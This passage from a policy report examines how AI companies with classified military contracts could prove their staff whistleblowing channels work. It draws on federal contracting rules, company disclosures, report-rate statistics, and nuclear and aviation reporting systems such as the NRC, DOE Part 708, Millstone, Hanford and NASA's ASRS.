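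The substantiation rate is the share of reports in which an investigation confirmed the main allegation. When a customer holds the evidence, the rate depends on how the company counts cases it could not decide. Suppose a company closes ten cases. It confirms four allegations, rejects four, and cannot decide two because the customer refused to share its logs. The rate is 40% of all closed cases, but 50% of those the company could decide. The company should publish the undecided cases separately, because they show how often the customer's refusal prevented an answer. A rate near zero could mean that the investigations or the reports were poor, while a rate near 100% could mean that staff report only what they can already prove.

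To check for retaliation, someone outside the reporter's management chain should compare the reporter's pay, performance ratings, assignments and clearance status with those of colleagues a year after the report. OpenAI follows up 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, which is probably too early to catch a bad annual review. A team of eight is too small for a statistical comparison, so the reviewer would have to read each file and speak to each reporter.

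Board minutes can show that directors heard about a case. They are much better evidence if they also record a question, a decision and a date for checking the result.

An outside audit is the strongest evidence if the auditor chooses which cases to examine and can speak to the people who reported them. For classified cases, the auditor must also have a clearance and a need-to-know. An audit that covers only the policy text adds no evidence beyond the policy itself.

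### What federal contract rules require

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's main purchasing rulebook, requires some of these documents. Its clause 52.203-13, *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), applies to contracts that the government expects to exceed $7.5 million and that last at least 120 days. Within 30 days of winning the contract, a company must have a written ethics code and make it available to every employee working on the contract.

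Within 90 days, the company must also set up training and an internal control system. The system must include a way for employees to report suspected improper conduct anonymously or confidentially, such as a hotline, and instructions that encourage them to use it. The company must put someone sufficiently senior in charge of the system and periodically evaluate whether it is effective. That evaluation is the closest the clause comes to requiring proof that a channel works, but the company does not have to publish it.

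The 90-day requirements do not apply to small businesses or to contracts for commercial products and services. The second exemption matters for AI because a company that sells the military nearly the same model it sells to banks may be providing a commercial service. If so, it would still need the written code, but this clause would not require it to have a hotline.

The clause also requires companies to report certain wrongdoing by their managers, employees, agents or subcontractors to the agency's inspector general in writing. They must do so when they have credible evidence of crimes involving fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery or illegal gratuities, or of false claims for government money. A military analyst belongs to none of those groups of people, so a company could comply fully with this duty without reporting an analyst's unlawful phone-tracking queries.

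A separate Pentagon clause requires contractors to inform employees of their rights under section 4701, in writing and in the main language of the workforce. The clause has no minimum contract value, covers commercial purchases, and applies to every subcontractor. On contracts above $7.5 million, contractors must also display posters for the Pentagon inspector general's hotline, unless they are selling a commercial product or service.

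To be eligible for a contract, a company must also state that it will not use confidentiality agreements to restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten part of the FAR on improper business practices, the contracting officer may rely on that statement unless there is reason to question it. The statement therefore shows that the company made a promise, and someone who wants to verify it can ask for a blank copy of the employment agreement.

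The rule leaves the government's own secrecy agreements, such as SF-312, in force. It also protects only reports to federal investigators, so a company could pass this test even if its agreements discouraged an engineer from talking to a member of Congress. Other laws might make those agreements unenforceable.

### Whether AI companies' agreements fall under these rules

These rules apply to procurement contracts. They would generally cover an other transaction agreement, such as Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon award, only if the parties wrote them into it, regardless of the agreement's size.

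| Requirement | Ordinary contract | Contract for a commercial product or service | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ethics code | Above $7.5 million and at least 120 days | Above $7.5 million and at least 120 days | If negotiated |
| Internal hotline, training and periodic reviews | Above $7.5 million and at least 120 days, except for small businesses | No | If negotiated |
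| Written notice of whistleblower rights | Yes | Yes | If negotiated |
| Pentagon hotline posters | Above $7.5 million | No | If negotiated |
| No restrictive confidentiality agreements | Yes | Yes | Probably only if negotiated |

OpenAI has not said what type of classified agreement it has, so outsiders cannot tell which column applies. If Google's deal is an ordinary contract, the government could well treat access to its commercial models as a commercial service, which would exempt Google from the hotline requirement. Google has a hotline anyway, but the Pentagon could not then use this clause to demand evidence that it works.

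A company may have duties under one agreement that it lacks under another. If Palantir supplied Claude under an ordinary procurement contract, the notice requirement would have passed to Anthropic as a subcontractor, even if Anthropic's own award did not include it. The clause also refers to a contractor's "employees" without limiting the notice to those who work on the contract, so one small Pentagon contract could oblige a company to notify its whole workforce.

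A notice sent to everyone could mislead some of the people who most need it. An engineer who works only under an other transaction agreement, or for an intelligence agency, might wrongly assume that section 4701 applies to them. A better notice would list the exceptions and name someone who can tell each employee which type of agreement covers their work. That person might need a clearance, because the existence of some contracts is secret.

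The government is rewriting the whole FAR. Since 1 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have followed DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3*, which adopts the rewritten FAR text and revises the department's own additions to it. The $7.5 million threshold, the written notice and the ban on restrictive confidentiality agreements have so far remained in place.

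In June 2026 the council that maintains the FAR proposed making the changes permanent. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, the proposal keeps the whistleblower protections and the requirement for ethics codes. The council published a second set of proposals, on other parts of the FAR, in September and planned a final set before the end of the year. The law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* that the proposals go further in places than the interim text. A company should therefore check the final wording before relying on the current exemptions.

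### ISO 37002 as a voluntary standard

A company exempt from the hotline requirement could still follow ISO 37002, the International Organization for Standardization's 2021 standard on whistleblowing systems. It gives guidance on receiving, assessing and addressing reports and concluding cases, and is based on trust, impartiality and protection. AIWI lists an ISO standard for internal whistleblowing systems among its references on what a good policy should contain.

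ISO 37002 makes recommendations and sets no requirements that a company can pass or fail, so "aligned with ISO 37002" is a weak claim unless the company produces records to support it. The standard recommends monitoring, internal audits and reviews by senior management, and a sceptical customer could ask for the latest records of each. It was not written for classified work, so a company using it would have to add the cleared recipients, approved rooms and customer permissions itself.

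### What five companies have published

AIWI rates the transparency of AI companies' reporting systems on three levels. A company reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy, Level 1 by publishing the policy, and Level 2 by publishing evidence of results. In AIWI's ratings, only OpenAI reaches Level 1 and no company reaches Level 2. Anthropic's rating does not appear to reflect the partial policy the company published in December 2025.

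In its response to Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic had written that it expected to "share more publicly in the near future". The partial policy met that expectation in part.

Google, Microsoft and Palantir publish codes of conduct, as US stock exchanges require of listed companies, and all three codes direct staff to a hotline. Microsoft went further in 2022, when it published a review by the law firm ArentFox Schiff of how it handled complaints of sexual harassment and gender discrimination. The review shows that a large technology company can let outsiders examine sensitive cases and publish the findings, but it does not show how Microsoft would handle a concern about a military customer.

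Palantir has had a channel much closer to what the engineer needs. A 2013 Forbes profile described the Batphone, a hotline that let engineers anonymously tell Palantir's directors about customer work they considered unethical. Forbes reported that Palantir had dropped a job involving public Facebook pages after one such call. This is a single press account, now 13 years old, and the job was not a classified military operation, but it is rare evidence of a company acting on an employee's objection to work for a customer.

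The table compares what the five companies had made public by early December 2026:

| Company | Evidence that a channel exists | Evidence that staff can use it | Evidence that it works | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy and hotline | Contract staff may use it, but no training or test results | None | Mentions cleared researchers but gives them no reporting route |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff may ask informal questions, but no training or test results | Promises quarterly updates to its board, but no results | None |
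| Google | Code of conduct and helpline | No training or test results | None | None |
| Microsoft | Code of conduct and hotline | No test results for concerns about customers | Outside review of harassment and discrimination complaints only | None |
| Palantir | Code of conduct and hotline | No training or test results | One press account from 2013 | None |

The last column is the most important for the engineer, and it is almost empty. Some of the companies may have good classified procedures described only to cleared staff. But most of a procedure is not secret. A company could publish how many recipients it has and how quickly it aims to arrange a meeting without revealing anything about a military operation.

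Survey answers can add detail, but they are still a company's description of itself. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said its whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. AIWI later found that OpenAI's 2026 policy left the independence of its Compliance team unclear. Both could be right, since a company may give its investigators powers that it does not write down. A redacted letter hiring an outside expert would be better evidence than either the survey answer or the policy.

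xAI, now part of SpaceX, gave worrying answers in the same survey. It said that its whistleblowing function needed management's approval to start an investigation, and that its policy did not provide for anonymous reports and protected only current employees. An engineer who objected to a customer that management valued would have depended on management to allow an inquiry. xAI may have changed the policy since, perhaps because of SB 53.

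Evidence of internal checking is also scarce in the companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could have an excellent audit team and still score 0% if its framework didn't mention the team.

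Publishing statistics about whistleblowing cases is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. AI companies publish no figures, even for their unclassified cases. They can reasonably argue that a few classified cases are harder to publish than the complaints of a large bank, but that argument does not apply to the unclassified ones.

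### What the number of reports can prove

A 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and smaller amounts at stake, as AIWI notes. The study covered nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic has used for anonymous reports. The study is the best-known evidence against treating a low number of reports as good news, as companies sometimes do.

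One plausible explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before a regulator or court gets involved. But the study cannot rule out that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer rules. All the companies in it had chosen to use a commercial hotline, and many reports to such hotlines concern ordinary workplace disputes. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure here, because an AI company might never face either over a military customer's misuse of its model.

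NAVEX also publishes an annual benchmark based on its clients' reports. In the 2025 edition, which covers 2024, the median organisation received slightly more than 1.5 reports per 100 employees, and the median substantiation rate was a little under half. These figures are a useful comparison for a company with 5,000 staff, but not for a small cleared team.

Suppose an AI company has 40 cleared staff, who report 1.5 concerns per 100 people a year. The expected number of reports is 40 × 0.015, or 0.6 a year. If reports arrive independently, the probability of a year with none is e^−0.6, or about 55%, even if the channel works perfectly.

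Silence is still weak evidence of a problem. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the channel is so badly broken that nobody would ever use it. A working channel would have a 55% chance of receiving no reports in a given year. After one silent year, the investor should raise the probability of a broken channel to about 65% (1 ÷ 1.55). After five silent years, it should be about 95%, because a working channel would have only a 5% chance of receiving nothing for that long.

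Even this overstates how informative a lack of reports is, because the benchmark covers every kind of complaint. If one report in ten concerned a customer's conduct, the team would expect 0.06 such reports a year and would receive none in 94% of years. The company would learn far more from testing the hotline twice a year than from waiting for the engineer, or anyone else, to report something.

### Publishing results from classified cases

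Government watchdogs already publish totals that include classified matters. The intelligence community's inspector general, for example, reports how many urgent concerns it receives without publishing their contents. An AI company could do much the same, using a format it had agreed with its customers in advance. A summary covering three years might read:

> From 2027 to 2029, cleared staff on our defence work raised nine concerns. A cleared recipient met eight of the nine people within five business days. We confirmed three allegations, rejected three and could not decide two. One case is still open. One person complained of retaliation, and an outside reviewer upheld the complaint.

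This invented summary is informative even though it names no customer, programme or network. The company could not decide a quarter of the cases it closed, which suggests it has trouble getting evidence from customers. Admitting to an upheld complaint reflects badly on the company, but makes it more believable than if it had reported only prompt meetings and satisfied staff.

Combining three years of figures makes it harder to connect a case with a particular operation, but if a company has only one classified customer, any total would still be about that customer. Such a company could publish a range, such as "fewer than five", or combine its figures with those of other companies. At the NAVEX rate, eight companies with 40 cleared staff each would expect 4.8 reports a year between them and would have less than a 1% chance of receiving none. A combined total of zero would therefore be a warning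 sign, although it would not show which company had the problem.

The details could go into a classified annex for cleared directors and the Pentagon's inspector general. For each case, the annex would list the contract, the allegation, the evidence the company requested and the customer's response. It should not name the person who reported the concern. Readers might still be able to identify someone on a small team, so the company should also limit who receives the annex.

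A company could misuse an annex to hide cases that are embarrassing but not secret. To prevent this, it should count every case from the annex in the public totals and publish the date the directors and the inspector general received the annex. The customer should be able to remove classified facts from the public summary, but not to change a total just because it looks bad. The contract should name someone outside the headquarters concerned to settle disagreements about whether a change protects classified facts or only avoids embarrassment.

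### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Outside auditors will soon start work at some of these companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

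The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Monitoring model safety would mainly involve examining how models behave, so the announced terms give little reason to expect the auditors to check reporting channels, for example by reading case logs or asking whether an engineer had suffered retaliation.

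The control standards that the companies are due to set in January 2027 could change this. Financial auditors often treat a hotline as part of a company's internal controls, so it would be natural to include one in the new standards. Stan also reports that board reviews are due in January, and directors could use them to ask for the auditor to examine reporting channels even if the standards leave them out.

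The accord would still leave out much of the classified work. Of the eight companies whose classified agreements the Pentagon announced in May, it covers only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection did not sign, and neither did Palantir. An auditor would also need a clearance and the customer's permission to read the file on a concern like the engineer's. Without either, the auditor could still arrange for someone at a customer site to send the standard notice, and could then measure how long the company took to offer a meeting.

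## How nuclear operators and weapons laboratories handle staff concerns

Since the 1990s, outsiders have checked how companies in the US nuclear industry treat staff who raise concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, interviews workers at their plants and publishes figures on the complaints it receives. The Department of Energy's weapons sites are a closer match for military AI work because contractors' employees, many with security clearances, do most of the work, and the government is both the customer and the site owner.

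### The rules at civil reactors

*Employee protection* (10 CFR 50.7, 2011) bars companies that hold or seek a reactor licence, and their contractors, from punishing employees for protected activities. These include reporting a suspected violation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the employer, and refusing to take part in one after pointing it out. If a company retaliates, the NRC can fine it or act against its licence, but an employee who wants their job back has to go to the Labor Department.

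The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarises a 1986 letter to Duke Power in which the agency rejected one operator's argument that a complaint made only to the employer did not count.

Reactor operators keep a corrective action programme, a log of faults that managers have to resolve. Most operators also have an employee concerns programme for staff who don't trust that route. Its investigators work outside line management and can keep an employee's name from their manager.

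The NRC expects operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. This expectation comes from a 1996 policy statement and 2005 guidance, neither of which is binding. So if a whole department has stopped raising concerns, the NRC usually starts by asking the operator to fix the problem, although it can punish an operator for retaliating against an individual engineer.

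### From complaint to inspection at St Lucie

A worker can take a concern to one of the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at the plant, or phone the agency. The NRC calls such a concern an allegation, meaning an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy. A review board decides whether to send inspectors, open an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the operator for an explanation.

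People working at the St Lucie plant in Florida made 20 allegations in 2024, up from four the year before, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The median for an operating site was three, and the NRC looks more closely at a two-reactor site when the number exceeds three times the median. Ten of the concerns at St Lucie were about a "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a perception that management discourages people from speaking up.

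The NRC passed some of the concerns to the company operating the plant for a response and sent inspectors. One team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and found that they felt free to raise concerns. A specialist in safety culture led a separate review of the operations department, which interviewed about 75 people. Most operators in that department would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers, and the reviewers blamed the behaviour of senior management.

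The NRC would have missed the problem if it had stopped after the first 12 interviews. An AI company could make the same mistake by surveying its whole workforce and concluding that the eight people on a classified programme are comfortable too. Most of the first 12 interviewees were reluctant to use the employee concerns programme for nuclear safety, which is also a warning about internal channels.

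Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025. On the second visit they spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems. Allegations from the site fell to three in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026). That could mean conditions had improved or people had given up complaining, but the interviews make improvement more likely.

### How often the NRC confirms a concern

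The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and their suppliers in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. An allegation usually contains one to three concerns. Over five years the NRC confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about materials. The 2024 rates were lower, at 18% and 39%, although some materials concerns were still open.

These rates are lower than the corporate hotline benchmark of a little under half. People often go to a regulator after their employer has rejected the complaint, so the NRC may see more doubtful or disputed cases. An AI company that confirmed a fifth of its classified reports would not necessarily be investigating them badly.

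The results for retaliation are less encouraging. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not confirmed any of the discrimination concerns it received in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the closed concerns that had enough initial evidence, workers had withdrawn 83% after the NRC offered them mediation or an investigation. The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and both sides agreed eight times. Only one of that year's mediations had produced a settlement by the following April.

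The NRC updates six tables of allegation figures every month, including one for allegations it has confirmed and another for those that led to regulatory action. It leaves out most small companies that handle nuclear materials because readers could more easily work out who had complained. The same risk would apply to a small cleared team at an AI company.

### Palisades and the NRC's overhaul

The Palisades plant in Michigan, which its owner Holtec is bringing back from permanent closure, had 12 allegations from people on site in the first nine months of 2026, more than any other reactor site in the NRC's table. NRC inspectors spent part of the summer there, and the agency published their findings on 13 October in its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). Most staff felt free to raise concerns, but the supply chain and quality assurance departments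 were "chilled", meaning that staff there were reluctant to speak up. This reluctance is especially serious in quality assurance, because that department is supposed to catch other people's mistakes.

Holtec's corrective action and employee concerns records had contained signs of trouble, but managers' responses had not worked. The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter, have an independent organisation evaluate the plant, and provide a plan for the evaluation within 30 days. The NRC found no violation and did not delay the restart, which continued (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*). By 30 November the reactor had been fuelled and had reached cold shutdown, a step towards operation (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*).

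The NRC does this work with a shrinking inspection programme. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told it to make oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce regulatory burdens. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. At a typical two-reactor site, hours would fall from 2,012 to about 1,250 a year. Commissioners adopted the new framework on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

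King, the NRC's executive director for operations, points out that events that could have led to serious accidents have fallen by about 60% since 2000. The agency plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. Both points are decent evidence that the NRC can spend less time inspecting equipment, but they do not show whether staff feel free to complain. The revisions also cover the inspections in which the NRC asks staff whether they do.

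Inspectors may also take on licensing work. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) quotes the Commission as wanting regional inspectors to help with it as resources shift away from oversight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* accuses the administration of interfering with the NRC's safety standards, though its immediate complaint is about security exercises.

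The ban on retaliation has survived the overhaul. An amendment of 30 March 2026 to a companion section, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2007), extended it to activities under Part 53, the new licensing rules for advanced reactors. The number of more serious enforcement actions taken by the NRC fell only slightly, from 73 in 2024 to 71 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Those figures cover every kind of violation and mostly predate the inspection cuts.

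### Millstone and the 1996 order

The NRC's strongest action on employee concerns came at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut run by Northeast Utilities. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, discovered that the plant was moving hot fuel from its oldest reactor into the storage pool too soon, sometimes only about 65 hours after shutdown instead of the required 250. He pressed managers for roughly two years before going to the NRC, whose staff had known about the practice and had not stopped it.

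*Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down. On 24 October the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent organisation, subject to NRC approval, to oversee it. Little Harbor Consultants took the job in 1997. It interviewed staff, examined how the utility handled their concerns, and reported to both the NRC and the utility.

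In December 1997 the NRC fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million, a record at the time. The agency allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, and lifted the oversight order in early 1999. The oldest reactor never reopened. Galatis had left the company.

The consultants had leverage that an ordinary corporate auditor lacks, because Northeast Utilities was losing money every day its reactors stood idle and needed the NRC's permission to restart them. An AI company could hire equally good consultants and ignore their findings without losing customers.

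Millstone also shows the risk of relying too heavily on a regulator. NRC inspectors had offices at the plant but did not stop the fuel moves, and the agency acted only after an engineer persisted and a magazine put the story on its cover.

### The Energy Department's contractor rule

The Department of Energy began protecting its contractors' staff in 1992 because the main federal whistleblower law covered only government employees. The department's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) explains that contractors run most DOE facilities and employ far more people there than the department does.

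The Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), known as Part 708, protects reports of substantial violations of law, specific dangers to health or safety, fraud, gross mismanagement and abuse of authority. It applies to contractors and subcontractors whose work relates directly to activities at a site the Department of Energy owns or leases. An AI company's engineer could probably use it while supporting a model at Los Alamos under such a contract, but not at a military headquarters.

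Staff can report to their employer generally, whereas the Pentagon contractor statute requires internal reports to go to someone responsible for investigating misconduct. They can also report to any contractor higher up the contracting chain, which would help an AI engineer whose company supplies its model through a larger firm.

Part 708 also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that they believe would violate a federal health or safety law, or that gives them a reasonable fear of serious injury. They must first ask the employer to fix the problem, and must report it within 30 days of refusing. Refusing to run the phone-tracking queries would not qualify, because surveillance is not a health or safety matter.

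Employees cannot use the rule if they improperly disclosed classified information while making the report, so an engineer who typed the queries into an ordinary hotline could lose the claim. A retaliation complaint cannot be confidential, because the department sends the employer a copy. The employee normally has 90 days to file. If the case goes ahead, an investigator from the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals can enter workplaces, copy records and take sworn statements.

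The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended Part 708 one year after the rule took effect unless the department extended it. It would have given several regulations on access to classified information five years before they expired, on the grounds that they protect personnel, facilities and information. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after receiving critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

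The department also has employee concerns offices at headquarters and its sites, and its larger contractors run their own. These offices take complaints about safety, security, fraud and mismanagement, and can refer them to whoever has the authority to investigate. A contractor employee can raise a concern with the government customer without going through the project manager, and can discuss classified details with suitably cleared staff in an approved place. No AI company has described a comparable office at a military customer.

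### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

These arrangements did not prevent a serious failure at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state. The Energy Department had hired Bechtel to build a plant there that would turn radioactive waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, who managed research for the project at Bechtel's subcontractor URS, doubted that the plant's tanks could keep the waste properly mixed. Settled material could trap flammable gas or, in the worst case, start a nuclear chain reaction.

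Bechtel had until 30 June 2010 to declare the mixing problem solved, and part of its fee depended on meeting the deadline. Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 unresolved issues to a meeting around that time. On 2 July he lost his place on the project, and URS moved him to a basement office where he had little to do.

Tamosaitis took the matter to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that oversees safety at the weapons sites. The board interviewed 45 people and collected more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 it concluded that the project had a flawed safety culture and that managers at the Energy Department and the contractor discouraged technical dissent.

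Bechtel and URS denied retaliating and said Tamosaitis's assignment had been coming to an end. The department accepted the board's recommendation but disputed some of its findings. The department's own review, published in January 2012, found that a significant number of staff were reluctant to raise concerns and that some Bechtel employees feared retaliation. Bechtel started a programme to improve the project's safety culture. Later that year the department halted work on parts of the plant because technical questions, including some about mixing, remained unanswered.

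URS laid Tamosaitis off in October 2013. He had sued under the nuclear whistleblower statute. In 2014 a federal appeals court revived the case against URS and ruled that he could have a jury trial. URS settled for $4.1 million in August 2015, five years after his removal, without admitting wrongdoing.

Hanford resembles the hypothetical case more than Millstone does. The government wanted the project to succeed, and the engineer, Tamosaitis, worked for a subcontractor of the main contractor. Both the government and the main contractor had reasons to want him to raise fewer concerns. The safety board was useful because it was independent of both, but it can only make recommendations, and it could not give him his job back.

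### Differing professional opinions

Many disputes at nuclear sites begin as technical disagreements in which nobody is accused of misconduct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department both have a procedure for these, called a differing professional opinion. The employee writes down why they think a decision is wrong, technical reviewers examine the argument, and a senior official gives a written answer. The Energy Department's version is open to contractor staff and covers environmental, safety and health concerns.

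In March 2026 the NRC cut its own target for settling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days, which it often missed, to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The target for a related process, used to object to a decision still under review, fell from 59 business days to between 11 and 15. Staff use the two processes about ten times a year at most. King says the reviews will be just as thorough because reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish and will spend more time on the issues that matter most for safety.

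Two trial cases under the new timetable took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were objections to decisions still under review, so they are weak evidence on whether 21 days is enough for a hard dispute over an established position. The process can also be opaque. An NRC employee formally objected to the part of King's own proposal that would change the threshold for recording minor inspection findings, and the NRC kept both the objection and its response private.

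This procedure would improve on OpenAI's safety track, which does not promise a written technical answer. Suppose a cleared researcher thinks a targeting model confuses hospitals with barracks too often to be used. The company could give the researcher's evidence to two cleared colleagues who had not worked on the model, and have a named executive reply within 20 business days. The procedure would be wrong for the phone-tracking queries, because the main questions there are who ordered them and whether they were lawful.

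### What an AI company could copy

The nuclear system only partly suits AI companies. A reactor operator employs the people who raise concerns and also controls the reactor, whereas an AI company employs the engineers but the military controls how it uses the model. The company can copy the parts of the nuclear system that deal with its own staff, but most of the parts that restrain the user require government involvement.

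| Nuclear practice | Could an AI company copy it alone? |
|---|---|
| Employee concerns office outside line management | Yes, but the customer must approve access to classified details |
| Written answers to technical dissent | Yes, with the same limit |
| Independent evaluation of whether staff feel free to speak | Yes, if the evaluators avoid classified subjects |
| Regular publication of complaint figures | Yes for unclassified work; classified totals need the customer's agreement |
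| Legal protection for any report to the employer | Partly, through promises in employment contracts |
| Outside inspectors at the customer's site | No |
| Standards that define a violation | Only if the customer accepts them in the contract |
| Power to stop the user's work | No, beyond withholding the company's own labour |

Site access is the hardest feature to replace. The NRC's resident inspectors can walk into a control room, and the safety board has representatives at several weapons sites. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records but normally visits only after a complaint. Congress or the department could station cleared inspectors wherever the military uses AI for targeting or intelligence, with the right to read logs without warning. OpenAI's cleared engineers are a poor substitute for such inspectors because the customer can ask them to leave.

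Galatis could point to a measurable breach, 65 hours instead of 250, but the engineer in the hypothetical case has no such measure of whether surveillance is "deliberate". An AI company could ask the customer to accept a rule that is easier to check, such as requiring an authorisation number on every query that links a US resident's name to location data. A query without a number would then breach the contract whatever the analyst intended, and the engineer could report it without seeing the order behind it. The number would not prove that the authorisation was lawful, but an inspector could use it to find the relevant file.

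People at several levels of the nuclear system can stop work. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and the Energy Department's worker safety rules let contractor staff stop a task that puts people in imminent danger. An AI company could promise not to punish an engineer who declines to keep fixing a slowdown in queries that look unlawful. It would be harder for the company to stop the queries themselves, particularly since the June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling systems they rely on. Someone inside the government would need the authority to suspend a disputed use, and that person should not report to the commander who wants the results.

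## How airlines, aircraft makers and defence contractors handle staff concerns

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both collects staff concerns and punishes violations. US aviation keeps these jobs further apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and licenses pilots, has NASA collect many reports of mistakes and hazards. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the reporting system.

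### NASA's reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United told its own pilots about the near miss but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 so that such warnings could reach pilots across airlines.

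Anyone can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), though most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles each report. Two analysts with aviation experience screen it within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. It publishes selected anonymised reports in a database and sends alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. NASA cannot order them to act, but after an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

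The FAA promises not to seek reporters' identities from NASA or to use their reports in enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still learn of a violation some other way, such as from a radar record. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can then find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
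- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, estimates that it receives about 126,000 a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their own systems. Processing them costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. This is the FAA's own account, but pilots' unions would have had good reason to publicise a breach.

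### Airline safety action programmes

Many of the forwarded reports start in an Aviation Safety Action Program, which an airline or repair company sets up by agreement with the FAA and, usually, a union. Each party has a representative on an event review committee, which reads employees' reports and tries to reach a consensus on what to do. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts if the employee completes any retraining or other corrective action. If the members cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it. The company can reject changes to its procedures that the committee recommends, but the reason must be recorded in the programme's database.

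The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for in-flight emergencies. It must also exclude reports involving the FAA's "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The FAA and the company can use a Big Five report as evidence against the person who wrote it. Contractors' staff can take part only if their employer's contract provides for it.

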